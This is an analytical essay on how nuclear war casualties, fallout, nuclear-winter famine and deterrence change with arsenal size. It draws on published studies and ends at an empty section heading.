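Neither study describes a war that could happen now. The United States has 400 silo missiles, so an attacker using two warheads on each would need about 800, not counting those aimed at control centres. Daugherty and colleagues assumed 2,232 for silos and control centres together. Using fewer warheads would reduce the number of deaths, but the American population is now about 50% larger than in the 1980 census they used, which would increase it.

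An arms race affects the number of fallout deaths mainly by adding silos, which would be attacked with ground bursts. China's new silos are in deserts, but the prevailing winds there would carry fallout east towards more crowded provinces, so a count of the people living near the silos would miss most of the victims.

### Why more warheads on cities add fewer deaths

A country has only so many large cities, and this limits how many people extra warheads can kill. Suppose the largest city in a country has 10 million people, the second largest has half as many, the third largest a third as many, and so on. If each warhead killed everyone in one city, and the attacker started with the largest, $N$ warheads would kill

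$$D(N) = 10 \text{ million} \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

The first 10 cities hold about 29 million people, the first 100 about 52 million, and the first 1,000 about 75 million. Past the first few cities, each doubling of the number of warheads adds about 7 million deaths. Going from 1,000 warheads to 2,000 would raise deaths by 9 per cent.

This overstates how quickly deaths would saturate, because no single warhead could kill everyone in a city of 10 million. If a warhead can kill at most 1 million people, the attacker would use ten on the largest city and five on the next, and deaths would rise more slowly at first.

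| Warheads | Deaths if one warhead destroys any city | Deaths if one warhead kills at most 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 million | 10 million |
| 100 | 52 million | 49 million |
| 1,000 | 75 million | 75 million |
| 2,000 | 82 million | 82 million |

The limit makes a threefold difference at 10 warheads and almost none at 100. Each extra warhead in an arsenal of a few dozen could therefore kill hundreds of thousands of people, while each extra warhead in an arsenal of a thousand would add far fewer deaths.

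Robert McNamara made a similar calculation for the Soviet Union in the 1960s, assuming one-megaton warheads and minimal protection against fallout. McKinzie and colleagues reprint his results, and the third column here is calculated from them.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Deaths per added warhead | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 250,000 | 50% |
| 200 | 46 million | 210,000 | 65% |
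| 400 | 68 million | 110,000 | 74% |
| 800 | 94 million | 65,000 | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 37,500 | 79% |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 22,500 | 80% |

As an attacker uses more warheads, the share of industry destroyed levels off much sooner than the share of people killed, because people also live in small towns and the countryside, where fallout can reach them. After the first 850 or so warheads, the attacker would be aiming at towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

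Reaching saturation takes more warheads if they are smaller. By the two-thirds rule, a 100-kiloton warhead damages less than a quarter of the area that a one-megaton warhead does, so McNamara's 400 warheads correspond to about 1,850 of 100 kilotons, more than either superpower currently has deployed. Counting deaths from fire greatly lowers the number needed. McKinzie's team calculated that if mass fires killed everyone within nine kilometres, 51 warheads of 475 kilotons could threaten a quarter of Russia's population, compared with 124 for the United States and 368 for China. Saturation could therefore set in at a few dozen warheads or at more than a thousand, depending on the yield and on whether Postol is right about fire.

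The official estimates that Burr collected show deaths rising as a country adds warheads, then leveling off once it has enough. A 1967 American study estimated that a Soviet first strike would have killed 48 million Americans in 1964 and would kill 91 million in 1968, because the Soviet Union was rapidly adding missiles. Estimated deaths from an American retaliatory attack on Soviet cities rose only from 77 million in 1964 to 81 million in 1967, because the United States already had more than enough warheads in 1964.

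On this evidence, China's build-up could add more to the direct deaths in a war than an American upload would. In 2019 China had few warheads that could reach the continental United States, and having several hundred could move it from the steep part of the curve to the flat part. The United States is already on the flat part against Russia, though less clearly against China, which has far more cities.

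#### What the city example leaves out

The example covers only one country, but a government that runs out of large cities to target in one enemy can target another enemy or the first enemy's allies. The Joint Chiefs' 1961 estimate of deaths from the full American attack rises from 108 million to 212 million when Chinese deaths are included.

It also leaves out what happens after the explosions. A secret American study from 1958 estimated that an American retaliatory attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies would kill 71 million people at once and that 196 million would be dead after 30 days. Fallout and untreated injuries must each account for many of the later deaths. An attack that destroyed most large cities would also destroy most large hospitals, along with the ports, refineries and warehouses that supply everyone else.

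Few people have studied these losses properly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a limited exchange could bring down water, power and food supplies far beyond the blast zones. Frankel and colleagues, who include former Pentagon researchers, report that existing models cannot track how damage to one of these systems spreads to another. Two studies of an attack on the American power grid started from the same conditions, but their results differed tenfold. Daugherty and colleagues thought that exposure, starvation and disease might kill at least as many people as the explosions.

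These later deaths probably level off at a higher number of warheads than blast deaths do, because people in towns that weren't hit would still need medicine and fuel. But a few hundred warheads might be enough to break the supply systems, and further warheads would then cause few more of these deaths.

### An estimate for a whole war

Rodriguez combined both kinds of attack in her 2019 model of a war between Russia and the NATO countries. She used the arsenals of the time, which were about 1,800 deployed American warheads, 1,600 Russian ones and 515 in Britain and France. For attacks on nuclear forces, she scaled the NRDC and Daugherty results in proportion to the number of warheads, which gave 14 million to 28 million deaths in all. For cities, she adapted calculations for Hiroshima-sized bombs to modern yields and estimated that Russian attacks on American cities would kill about 48 million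 people and American attacks on Russian cities about 56 million. She multiplied each of those figures by her estimate of the chance that the attack would happen.

The result was 51 million deaths, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 million to 75 million. In a more pessimistic version, in which both sides aimed only at cities and were much more likely to use hundreds of warheads, the result was about 88 million deaths.

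The interval describes Rodriguez's uncertainty about the average death toll, not the range of death tolls that different wars might cause. Her figures imply at most 28 million deaths if neither side attacked cities and about 120 million to 130 million if both did, and both outcomes fall outside the interval. The formula for expected severity uses the average, but the average is a poor description of any particular war.

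Her average for cities may also be too high, because she describes putting the expected number of warheads, about 230 for the Russian attack, into a formula for deaths. That overstates the average when deaths level off as more warheads are used. In the city example, a war that is equally likely to involve 10 warheads or 450 has an average of 230. The formula gives 60 million deaths for 230 warheads, but the average of the deaths from 10 and from 450 is only 48 million. But she also left out some things that would raise the figure, including mass fires and population growth since the older studies.

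If both countries doubled their arsenals and everything else in her model stayed the same, deaths from attacks on forces would double, from about 21 million to about 42 million, and deaths in cities would rise only slightly. Deaths from attacks on forces would double because she assumes they are proportional to the number of warheads, which is reasonable only if the number of silos and bases doubled too. Firing more warheads at the same silos would thicken the fallout but kill fewer additional people than firing them at new sites.

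### Estimates from 2026

Researchers have returned to the subject this year, but the figures for direct deaths are still mostly old. Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists, published the collection *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) after a workshop in Stockholm. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) puts direct deaths in the tens to hundreds of millions, a range taken from previous studies. According to the summary of his Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon thinks that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout would.

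Toon's figure is far above Rodriguez's average partly because Toon describes what could happen if warheads hit cities, as in the 2008 scenarios he and his colleagues built for thousands of warheads and several countries. The National Academies' 2025 study of the environmental effects of nuclear war mainly covers what happens to the smoke.

The most useful older estimate for small arsenals is from Toon and his colleagues, who calculated in 2007 that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could kill more than 21 million people in India and Pakistan, or about 210,000 per bomb. They estimated that 50 such bombs on the most densely populated American targets would kill about 4 million people, or 81,000 per bomb. India and Pakistan together have about 360 warheads, less than three per cent of the world's total. If 100 of those were aimed at cities, they could kill more people than McKinzie's team expected 1,289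 American warheads aimed at Russian nuclear forces to kill.

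## Smoke, cooling and famine as more warheads are used

A war between India and Pakistan could also kill people in countries that no warhead hit. Burning cities give off black smoke, and if enough of it reaches the stratosphere, the calm layer of air above the weather, it can shade the whole planet for years, cool it and shrink harvests. Researchers call this nuclear winter. Its severity depends on the soot loading, which is the mass of black smoke that reaches the stratosphere, measured in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes.

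In the most detailed estimates, famine would kill nine to eighteen times as many people as the explosions. Researchers disagree most about the first steps, in which a city burns and its smoke rises.

### From a burning city to a lost harvest

The soot loading from a war is roughly

$$S = N \times A \times F \times c \times e \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of explosions that start large fires in built-up areas, $A$ the area each one burns, $F$ the fuel (anything combustible) per unit of area, $c$ the share of the fuel that burns, $e$ the mass of soot per unit of fuel burned, and $h$ the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. The middle four terms come from a standard equation for smoke from burning vegetation, which the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) applies to nuclear explosions too.

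Only $N$ is a count of warheads, and the area burned depends on yield. Toon and colleagues start from the 13 square kilometres that burned at Hiroshima and assume that burned area is proportional to yield, which gives 87 square kilometres for a 100-kiloton warhead. On this assumption, ten 100-kiloton warheads burn the same area as a single one-megaton warhead, although they flatten twice as much.

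The amount of fuel depends on the target, and Toon's team estimates it at 11 tonnes per resident plus 8 kilograms per square metre of city. They assume that all of it burns, that each kilogram produces 20 grams of soot, and that rain washes out a fifth of the soot as it rises. The table applies their formula to a single 100-kiloton warhead.

| Residents per square kilometre | Fuel per square metre | Soot from one warhead | Warheads needed for 5 Tg |
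|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 14 kg | 0.02 Tg | 257 |
| 5,000 | 63 kg | 0.09 Tg | 57 |
| 20,000 | 228 kg | 0.32 Tg | 16 |

The share of soot that reaches the stratosphere depends on the kind of fire. In a firestorm, many fires merge, draw in air from all sides and send up a single column of smoke. The 1943 Hamburg firestorm sent smoke up an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres. In a conflagration, such as the Great Chicago Fire, the flames move along a front, and the smoke tends to stay lower.

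Rain usually clears smoke from the lower air within weeks. There is almost no rain in the stratosphere, so soot there can last for years. Sunlight also heats black soot, which warms the air around it, and the warm air rises and carries the soot higher. Some of the smoke from the Australian wildfires rose from 14 to 30 kilometres in this way between January and March 2020.

Soot in the stratosphere absorbs sunlight before it reaches the ground. According to the National Academies, land begins to cool within a few months, while the upper ocean takes about a decade to adjust fully. If a war lifted several teragrams of soot, the cooling would peak two to four years later. Frost would shorten the growing season, and rainfall would drop. Toon's team expects 5 teragrams of soot to cut rainfall in the Asian monsoon region by 40 per cent.

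Soot also damages the ozone layer, which would let more ultraviolet light through as the smoke thinned. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review of the research, reports that the extra ultraviolet light seems to harm crops only in the largest wars. The review also describes how trade would break down and how countries hit by warheads would lose much of their fertiliser and pesticide industry.

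### Estimates for wars of different sizes

The largest war that Toon and colleagues modelled in 2008 has 4,400 explosions of 100 kilotons each, or 440 megatons in all. Russia fires 1,000 warheads at the United States and 200 each at Britain, France, Germany, Japan, India and Pakistan. The United States fires 1,100 each at Russia and China. Both countries aim every warhead at populated areas, starting with the most densely populated. Toon's team estimated that this war would kill or injure 770 million people and produce 180 Tg of soot. By their calculations, 75 Tg would be enough to lower temperatures to those of the last Ice Age.

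The United States and Russia do not have enough strategic warheads deployed today to fight that war. Even if both loaded all the warheads they could, nearly three-quarters of them would have to reach a city for a war of that size.

In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers, including Toon and Alan Robock, estimated how smoke from nuclear war would cause famine. They modelled six soot loadings, the first five from wars between India and Pakistan and the sixth from the 4,400-warhead war, with its soot rounded down to 150 Tg.

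| Soot | Warheads on cities | Yield of each | Direct deaths | Change in world food supply | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 15 kt | 27 million | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 15 kt | 52 million | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 50 kt | 97 million | −17% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 | 100 kt | 127 million | −28% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 100 kt | 164 million | −37% | 2.5 billion |
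| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 100 kt | 360 million | −77% | 5.3 billion |

Average temperatures over cropland would fall by up to 1.5°C in the smallest case and 14.8°C in the largest. The table can show more food after the smallest war because of its assumption that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals.

The last column also rests on the assumptions that people eat all the stored food in the first year, that every country stops trading food, and that each government feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 calories a day each and gives the rest nothing. This leads to fewer deaths than sharing too little food among everyone would. The modelling leaves out some things that would save lives, such as switching to hardier crops or growing food without sunlight. It also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase deaths.

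The assumption about trade matters most in the small wars. If every country had stopped trading food in 2010, with normal harvests, the team's figures imply that about 5 per cent of people, or 350 million, would have gone without food, more than the 255 million in the first row. If countries shared food equally, the world could feed everyone after a 5 Tg war without giving up meat. It could do so after a 47 Tg war only if people ate all the animal feed and wasted nothing. After a 150 Tg war, there would not be enough food for everyone, however it was shared.

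The severity of famine after a small nuclear war would depend heavily on whether exporters kept selling food. They might not, since many countries banned food exports in 2007 and 2008, when world production was less than 1 per cent short. Even the smallest of the six wars would cut crop calories by about 7 per cent, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961.

A newer crop study, led by Yuning Shi at Penn State, found similar losses. It estimated that annual maize production would fall by 7 per cent after about 5 Tg of soot and by 80 per cent after about 150 Tg, according to PreventionWeb. The team simulated maize at 38,572 locations, according to ScienceAlert's *A nuclear winter could destroy much of the world's food supply*. The agreement makes the step from cooling to lost harvests more credible, but it doesn't show how much soot a war would produce, because both teams took that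 amount as given.

### Whether modern cities would burn like Hiroshima

The main challenge to forecasts of global cooling and famine comes from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues there simulated a burning city in detail, including how the fire would spread and how high its smoke would rise, and applied the results to a war between India and Pakistan. *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, an online essay on nuclear winter, summarises their finding as modest, regional effects on climate. Other groups had found that the same war would cause years of global cooling and mass famine.

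Much of the gap comes from how much fuel each team assumed. The Los Alamos team assumed about 10 kilograms per square metre and argued that Indian and Pakistani cities, which are mostly concrete, would not burn as Hiroshima did. Under Toon's formula, that little fuel corresponds to fewer than 200 residents per square kilometre. A third team, led by Benjamin Wagman, tried 160 kilograms, which corresponds to about 14,000 residents. When it used the Los Alamos figure instead, the smoke stayed low, rain removed it, and the global climate did not change.

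Surveys of real buildings give fuel loads between the two assumptions. The National Academies cite an inventory of American cities that found 14 to 21 kilograms of fuel per square metre on average, with about 13 in residential districts and 44 in industrial ones. In Kanpur, India, homes held about 30 kilograms per square metre of floor. If three-storey houses like those covered half the ground, the city would have about 45 kilograms per square metre of ground. Fuel per resident also varies within a city, from 3.2 to 37.9 tonnes across districts in Washington, so a single figure of 11 tonnes could be badly wrong for any one target.

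Doubts about firestorms are older than the Los Alamos study. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment reported that some experts thought American and Soviet cities had too little fuel for firestorms. The atomic bombing of Nagasaki burned about a quarter as much area as the bombing of Hiroshima, perhaps because hills blocked the heat and there was less to burn.

Critics of the Los Alamos work reply that it simulated only about 40 minutes of fire, although a city would burn for hours, and that it used too little fuel. The Los Alamos team later simulated a fire with more than 700 kilograms of fuel per square metre. It became a firestorm, but little of the soot reached the stratosphere. Critics find this hard to reconcile with the tall column of smoke in a photograph taken over Hiroshima about three hours after the bombing, but the photograph does not show how much soot the column held.

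Other evidence supports higher plumes. The National Academies cite recent simulations in which water vapour condensing in the smoke releases heat, which lifts the smoke several kilometres further. Even if the fire itself does not carry smoke into the stratosphere, sunlight can lift it the rest of the way.

Blacker smoke absorbs more sunlight, which lifts it higher. Most studies of nuclear winter assume pure soot, but the smoke that the Australian fires put in the stratosphere was only about 2.5 per cent soot, and most of it stayed below about 22 kilometres. If smoke from cities were like that, it would clear sooner than the models predict. It would also contain far more organic matter, which blocks sunlight too. Adding 15 Tg of organic matter to 5 Tg of soot reduced first-year sunlight by about a further 20 per cent in one model and 75 per cent in another. Model estimates of how long 5 Tg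 of pure soot would last range from two or three years to about eight.

The Los Alamos result is a good reason to doubt that every warhead aimed at a city would start a firestorm, especially in concrete cities or thinly built suburbs. It is much weaker evidence that hundreds of large warheads on dense cities would be harmless to the climate, because the outcome depends heavily on how much material there is to burn, and nobody has measured that in most of the relevant cities.

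Researchers can partly check the models against wildfires. An August episode of Fire Science Show (2026), a podcast for fire engineers, discussed satellite measurements showing that megafires slightly cool the whole planet. These measurements give researchers a reference point for how much smoke it would take to change the climate, but researchers cannot use them to tell how a bombed city would burn.

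### What the National Academies concluded

Congress ordered the National Academies study in 2021 because many of the original assumptions dated from the 1980s. The committee reviewed the research but ran no models, and its remit excluded fallout. It proposed four war scenarios for other researchers to simulate. The numbers are based on the assumption, also made in several earlier studies, that each side uses about half of its available weapons. The yields in the table are sums of the National Academies figures.

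| War | Explosions | In or next to cities | Total yield | Yield in or next to cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 815 Mt | 88 Mt |
| United States and China | 400 | 180 | 154 Mt | 84 Mt |
| India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 3 Mt | 0.4 Mt |
| A single warning shot | 1 | 0 | 0.02 Mt | 0 |

A war of 400 warheads between the United States and China would put nearly the same total yield on cities as a war of 2,000 between the United States and Russia. If the area burned is proportional to yield, as Toon's team assumes, the two wars would produce about the same amount of soot from cities. The comparison is rough because this rule may overstate the fires from the largest warheads, and the fires around them would overlap.

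These wars would also produce much less soot than the ones in the famine estimates. The American-Russian war puts a fifth as much yield on cities as Toon's 4,400-warhead war, which suggests about 36 Tg of soot instead of 180. The Indian-Pakistani war puts about a quarter as much yield on cities as the war estimated to produce 5 Tg, which suggests a little over 1 Tg. The committee did not make these soot estimates. It thinks most warheads would go to military targets outside cities, but it says the number of explosions could be more than double its figures or less than half.

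The National Academies committee concluded that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about how leaders would use the weapons, how cities would burn and how societies would respond. It found that existing models of urban fires were inadequate, that nobody knew how much soot rain would remove, and that nearly all the research on the oceans relied on a single model. It recommended that several groups simulate the same war scenarios with different models, as climate scientists do for global warming.

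At the launch in June 2025, the committee asked researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This is sensible when choosing a typical war, but leaving out the extreme cases would make an estimate of expected severity far too low.

### Where more warheads matter most

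The 2022 estimates suggest that famine at first grows faster than the number of warheads, then more slowly. Increasing the number of Hiroshima-sized bombs from 100 to 250, a factor of 2.5, leaves 3.6 times as many people without food. Doubling the number of 100-kiloton warheads from 250 to 500 leaves only about a fifth more people without food. Going from 500 to 4,400, almost nine times as many warheads, roughly doubles the number of people without food.

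Famine grows slowly at first because the food system has some slack. People can eat animal feed, waste less and draw on stores, so a small harvest loss need not starve anyone if countries keep trading. Once the slack is gone, each further loss leaves people with less to eat.

Three things flatten the curve as more warheads are used. First, attackers run out of dense cities. In Toon's calculations, half of the soot from a 2,000-warhead attack would come from the first 510 warheads if the target were China, the first 547 if it were Russia, and the first 661 if it were the United States. Soot therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of warheads, so four times as many warheads produce twice as much soot. If the United States and Russia both loaded their missiles and bombers to capacity and still used half of their deployed warheads, there would be 76 per cent more explosions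 but, even if all of them hit cities, only about a third more soot.

The areas burned by different warheads can also overlap. In the late 1980s Brian Bush, Richard Small and colleagues modelled a Soviet attack on 3,030 American bases, refineries, harbours and similar targets, with a 500-kiloton warhead for each. They found only 348 separate areas that would burn. The attack did not aim at cities, but it destroyed half of the country's urban area. By Toon's method it would produce about 21 Tg of soot, while 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons aimed at cities would produce 28 Tg with one-fifteenth of the yield.

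The second limit is sunlight, because each layer of soot can block only the light that the layers above it let through. The National Academies fitted a curve to published simulations, using the soot still in the stratosphere in the second year after a war. The ground normally receives a global average of about 184 watts of sunlight per square metre.

| Soot in the second year | Sunlight lost (watts per square metre) | Loss for each added Tg |
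|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 15 | 3.0 |
| 25 Tg | 61 | 2.3 |
| 50 Tg | 92 | 1.2 |
| 100 Tg | 115 | 0.5 |
| 150 Tg | 121 | 0.1 |

The simulations consistently show that the loss is proportional to the soot up to about 5 Tg. The evidence that it flattens above that comes only from simulations by Toon's team, although the physics behind the flattening is not in dispute.

The third limit is that once a country has lost nearly all its food, more smoke can reduce its food supply only a little further. Even if Americans ate half of their animal feed, the 2022 team expected the American food supply to fall by 79 per cent after 47 Tg of smoke and by 99 per cent after 150 Tg.

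With the same number of warheads, larger yields cause more famine. In the 2022 table, 250 warheads of 15 kilotons leave 926 million people without food, and 250 of 100 kilotons leave 2.1 billion. India and Pakistan have few enough warheads that larger yields or larger stockpiles would each greatly increase the number of people without food.

The climate effects are least certain when few warheads are used. The National Academies report cites Wagman's finding that fires whose smoke rose only 2 to 4 kilometres had a negligible effect on climate. If most modern cities burned like that, the soot loading would stay low even after a thousand explosions, because the threshold for a large effect would be the amount of fuel in each city rather than the number of warheads.

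This uncertainty does not shrink as a war grows. Errors about the fuel in individual cities would partly cancel out over hundreds of explosions, but an error about how modern cities burn in general would affect the estimates for all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance that the 2022 estimates are right, and that otherwise almost no soot would reach the stratosphere. The expected number of people without food after the 500-warhead war would be about 1.25 billion, but the actual number would be either 2.5 billion or very few.

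### Whether more than 100 warheads would harm their owner

Because smoke spreads around the world, a country that burned its enemy's cities might starve its own people. For this reason, Robock and Toon have argued for a limit of 100 warheads worldwide, and the risk researcher Seth Baum has argued for 50. Pearce and Denkenberger (2018), in *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities*, propose 100 for each country, arguing that none should own more than it could use without unacceptable harm to itself.

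They deliberately make the attack as easy on the attacker as they can. Every warhead hits its target, no one retaliates and no fallout drifts home. They also assume that soot grows with the square root of the number of warheads, which fits Toon's figures well. They then estimate how many Americans would starve if the United States carried out the attack:

| American warheads used abroad | Soot | Expected American deaths from starvation |
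|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 30 Tg | 5 million |
| 1,000 | 12 Tg | 140,000 |
| 100 | 4 Tg | 0 |

These figures are a strong argument against firing thousands of warheads at cities, but they do not establish a limit of 100. The harm begins somewhere between 100 and 1,000 warheads, and there are no calculations for the numbers in between.

For 100 warheads, they base their case against the United States on food prices. They estimate that about 5 per cent of Americans would be severely short of food and that the country's food bill would rise by more than $12 trillion over a decade. The $12 trillion figure is probably several times too high, because they take an estimate that grain prices would triple and apply it to the shop price of flour, which was $1.15 a kilogram in 2015. Wheat sold for about $0.20 a kilogram, and if only the wheat price tripled, the increase would be about a sixth as large.

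Their case for China, India, Pakistan, Britain, Israel and North Korea assumes that trade and industry would collapse. They estimate that if farms went back to pre-industrial yields, 60 per cent of China's population would die, and that a 10 per cent loss of harvest would raise this to 70 per cent. In Britain the toll would rise from 50 to 60 per cent. The smoke therefore adds at most ten percentage points, and the assumed collapse of industry accounts for the rest. They do not show that 100 distant explosions would shut down Chinese or British industry.

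The 2022 famine estimates support the argument better, at least for some countries. With 16 Tg of soot, no food trade and half of animal feed going to people, the food supply falls by 41 per cent in China and 56 per cent in Russia, but hardly at all in the United States. Toon's team estimates that the 144 warheads on one American submarine, at 100 kilotons each, could produce 23 Tg if they hit Chinese cities. A hundred such warheads would produce at least 16 Tg. If Toon is right about the fires, Russia could lose more than half of its food by firing 100 such warheads at Chinese cities, so a limit of 100 might be too high for Russia. Russia might lose almost nothing if the Los Alamos team is right.

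The limit also applies only to warheads that hit cities. In the National Academies' largest war scenario, four-fifths of the 2,000 explosions are outside cities. Pearce and Denkenberger accept that attacks on nuclear forces would produce less smoke, but argue that threatening those forces would deter an enemy less than threatening cities does. Supporters of counterforce reject that claim, so the argument is unlikely to persuade a government that wants warheads to destroy silos.

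Even a government that planned to attack only cities might need more than 100 warheads to be sure that 100 survived an enemy attack. One proposed solution is to put the warheads on submarines or aircraft, but a country like Britain, which normally has one submarine at sea, could count on only a fraction of its warheads surviving.

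## Whether larger arsenals make war less likely

Limiting every country to 100 warheads would probably make a nuclear war less severe, but if the limit also made war more likely, more people might die on average. Defenders of large arsenals accept that more warheads could kill more people, but argue that leaders who fear those warheads are less likely to start a war.

### The break-even rule

Expected deaths per year depend on both halves of the argument:

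$$\text{Expected deaths per year} = P \times D$$

If a build-up doubles the expected severity of a nuclear war, expected deaths fall only if it also cuts the yearly chance of war by more than half. If it multiplies severity by $k$, the chance of war has to fall below $1/k$ of what it was for expected deaths to fall.

Martin Hellman (2009), a Stanford engineer, used the same arithmetic to compare nuclear war with nuclear terrorism. He estimated that a terrorist attack would be unlikely to kill 100,000 people and that a full-scale war would probably kill over a billion. Terrorism would therefore be the greater risk only if war were at least 10,000 times less probable.

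In the invented example that introduced expected severity, doubling both arsenals raised the average death toll of a war from 14.7 million to 17.7 million. The chance of war would have to fall by about 17 per cent to offset this. When the bigger arsenals also made the largest war twice as likely, the average rose to 32.6 million, and the chance of war would have to fall by 55 per cent.

Saturation seems to support larger arsenals, because if extra warheads add few deaths, even a small drop in the chance of war would justify them. But it also makes extra warheads less useful as a deterrent. By McNamara's figures, 1,200 warheads would kill 109 million Soviet citizens and 1,600 would kill 118 million, and it is hard to imagine a government that would accept the first number but be deterred by the second. The case for more warheads therefore has to rest mainly on ensuring that enough survive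 an attack, or on the political value of having more than the other side.

### How many warheads deter

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz shared Jervis's view that a state needs only a secure second strike. *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* (Kugler and Zagare, 1990) traces this view to the strategist Bernard Brodie, who argued in 1946 that the absolute cost of nuclear war would deter attackers. On this view, if both sides would lose their cities, it hardly matters which would lose more. Waltz's slogan "more may be better" was about the number of nuclear-armed states, and he saw little use in piling up warheads.

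Critics reply that governments have acted as if numbers matter. According to *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, recent studies find that states have constantly tried to cancel out their rivals' advantages and to make their rivals' forces easier to destroy. Jervis thought leaders who did this were mistaken. But a mistaken belief can still affect whether a leader starts a war, so even if he was right about the weapons, he could be wrong about how people would act.

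The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito made the best-known argument that large arsenals bring safety. In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (1984), they used a model of a missile war to argue that an arms race can lead to peace and disarmament can lead to war, depending on the size of each side's arsenal at the start and end.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose two sides have $x$ and $y$ warheads, each warhead fired at the other side's forces destroys $f$ warheads on average, and neither side will attack if it expects at least $T$ enemy warheads to survive. Both sides deter each other when

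$$y - fx \geq T \quad \text{and} \quad x - fy \geq T$$

With equal arsenals, each side needs at least $T/(1-f)$ warheads. If $T$ is 100, the number of survivors on each side depends on arsenal size and accuracy as follows:

| Warheads on each side | Survivors if $f$ = 0.5 | Survivors if $f$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75 | 30 |
| 200 | 100 | 40 |
| 500 | 250 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 200 |

Intriligator and Brito concluded that the growth in superpower arsenals during the 1960s and 1970s had made war less likely and had made deterrence less vulnerable to improvements in weapons. For example, if each side has 150 warheads, neither deters the other. With 200 each, both are deterred, but a more accurate missile would end that deterrence. With 1,000 each, deterrence would survive the more accurate missile, and if missiles did not improve, one side could grow to 1,800 warheads before the other's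 1,000 stopped being enough to deter it.

Their argument depends heavily on $f$. If $f$ is 1 or more, no number of warheads is enough. In the earlier example of silo missiles with ten warheads each, 200 attacking warheads destroyed about 920, so $f$ was 4.6. For submarines that an enemy cannot find, $f$ is close to zero, and 100 warheads are enough. Hiding warheads therefore gives the same protection as adding hundreds more. Intriligator and Brito themselves found that a race to build better weapons could make a crisis less stable.

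Building up to a large arsenal may also be dangerous. Intriligator and Brito estimate that the superpowers reached the safe region of their model around 1974, after a period when neither could deter the other and one when only the stronger could. Kugler and Zagare point out that no war followed, and that the Soviet Union did not attack China's much smaller force either. They think the model can explain this only as luck. Another explanation, which would support Waltz, is that deterrence takes far fewer warheads than the model assumes. Caughley reports that the worst crises came early, over Cuba in 1962 and between India and Pakistan soon after their 1998 tests, which is evidence for the danger the model predicts. China may be going through a similar period now.

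The safety margin also means more deaths if deterrence fails. With $f$ at 0.5, an attacker would face 100 surviving warheads if both sides had 200, and 500 if both had 1,000. If all of them hit cities in the earlier example, in which one warhead kills at most a million people, deaths would rise from 49 million to about 67 million. To keep expected deaths from rising, the larger arsenals would have to cut the chance of war by more than a quarter, before counting famine.

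Other modellers who changed the assumptions mostly found that arms races were unlikely to produce a stable peace, and that mutual cuts to moderate levels would not make war more likely.

### Superiority and resolve

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that having more warheads than the opponent matters even when both sides can retaliate. He treats a crisis as brinkmanship, in which two states raise the shared risk of nuclear war until one gives way. He reasons that the state with the larger arsenal would suffer less in a war, so it can run a higher risk and should win more crises.

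Saturation limits this effect too. Suppose a third more enemy warheads would raise a country's deaths from 109 million to 118 million. A government that weighed risks in proportion to deaths, and would run a 1 per cent risk of the smaller war, would run a 0.92 per cent risk of the larger one. The enemy would therefore gain very little from the extra warheads. Charles Glaser, reviewing Kroenig's later book in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, thought it failed to overturn the long-standing argument that superiority means little when each side can destroy the other.

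Even if Kroenig is right about who wins crises, superiority could make war more or less likely. A superior state might frighten its opponent into backing down early, or it might push harder and bring both closer to war. Only one side can be superior, so if the United States and China both doubled their arsenals, neither would gain resolve relative to the other.

### Nuclear peace and smaller wars

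If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, both may feel safer starting a smaller one. This is called the "stability-instability paradox". Caughley cites a 2009 study by Robert Rauchhaus, which found that two nuclear-armed states were much less likely to fight a war with each other but more likely to have lower-level conflicts. Rauchhaus's results implied that nuclear weapons on both sides made war about 2.7 million times less likely. When Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reworked the statistics in 2015, they found no significant effect on either wars or smaller clashes. There are so few pairs of nuclear-armed states that one case, such as the 1999 Kargil fighting between India and Pakistan, can greatly change the results.

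Trager's model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024) formalizes the paradox. A strong incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, because leaders fear it would escalate to nuclear war. A build-up that made both sides' retaliatory forces safer could therefore make conventional war more likely, which is one of the main ways a nuclear war might start. *Threading the Needle* (2025) suggests this danger is limited. A state that wants to coerce a nuclear rival with a small conventional war has to win it while holding back enough to avoid escalation, and opportunities to do that should be rare.

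Some people make the broader claim that nuclear weapons have saved lives by preventing great wars. A chart in the American government's 2018 nuclear policy review seemed to support this by showing unusually low war deaths since 1945. Scouras reports that he and his colleagues could not reproduce the chart, and that a corrected version showed death rates since the Second World War similar to those in many earlier periods. In any case, the chart compared war deaths before and after nuclear weapons existed, so it could not show whether 5,000 of them keep the peace better than 500.

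### Evidence from nuclear crises

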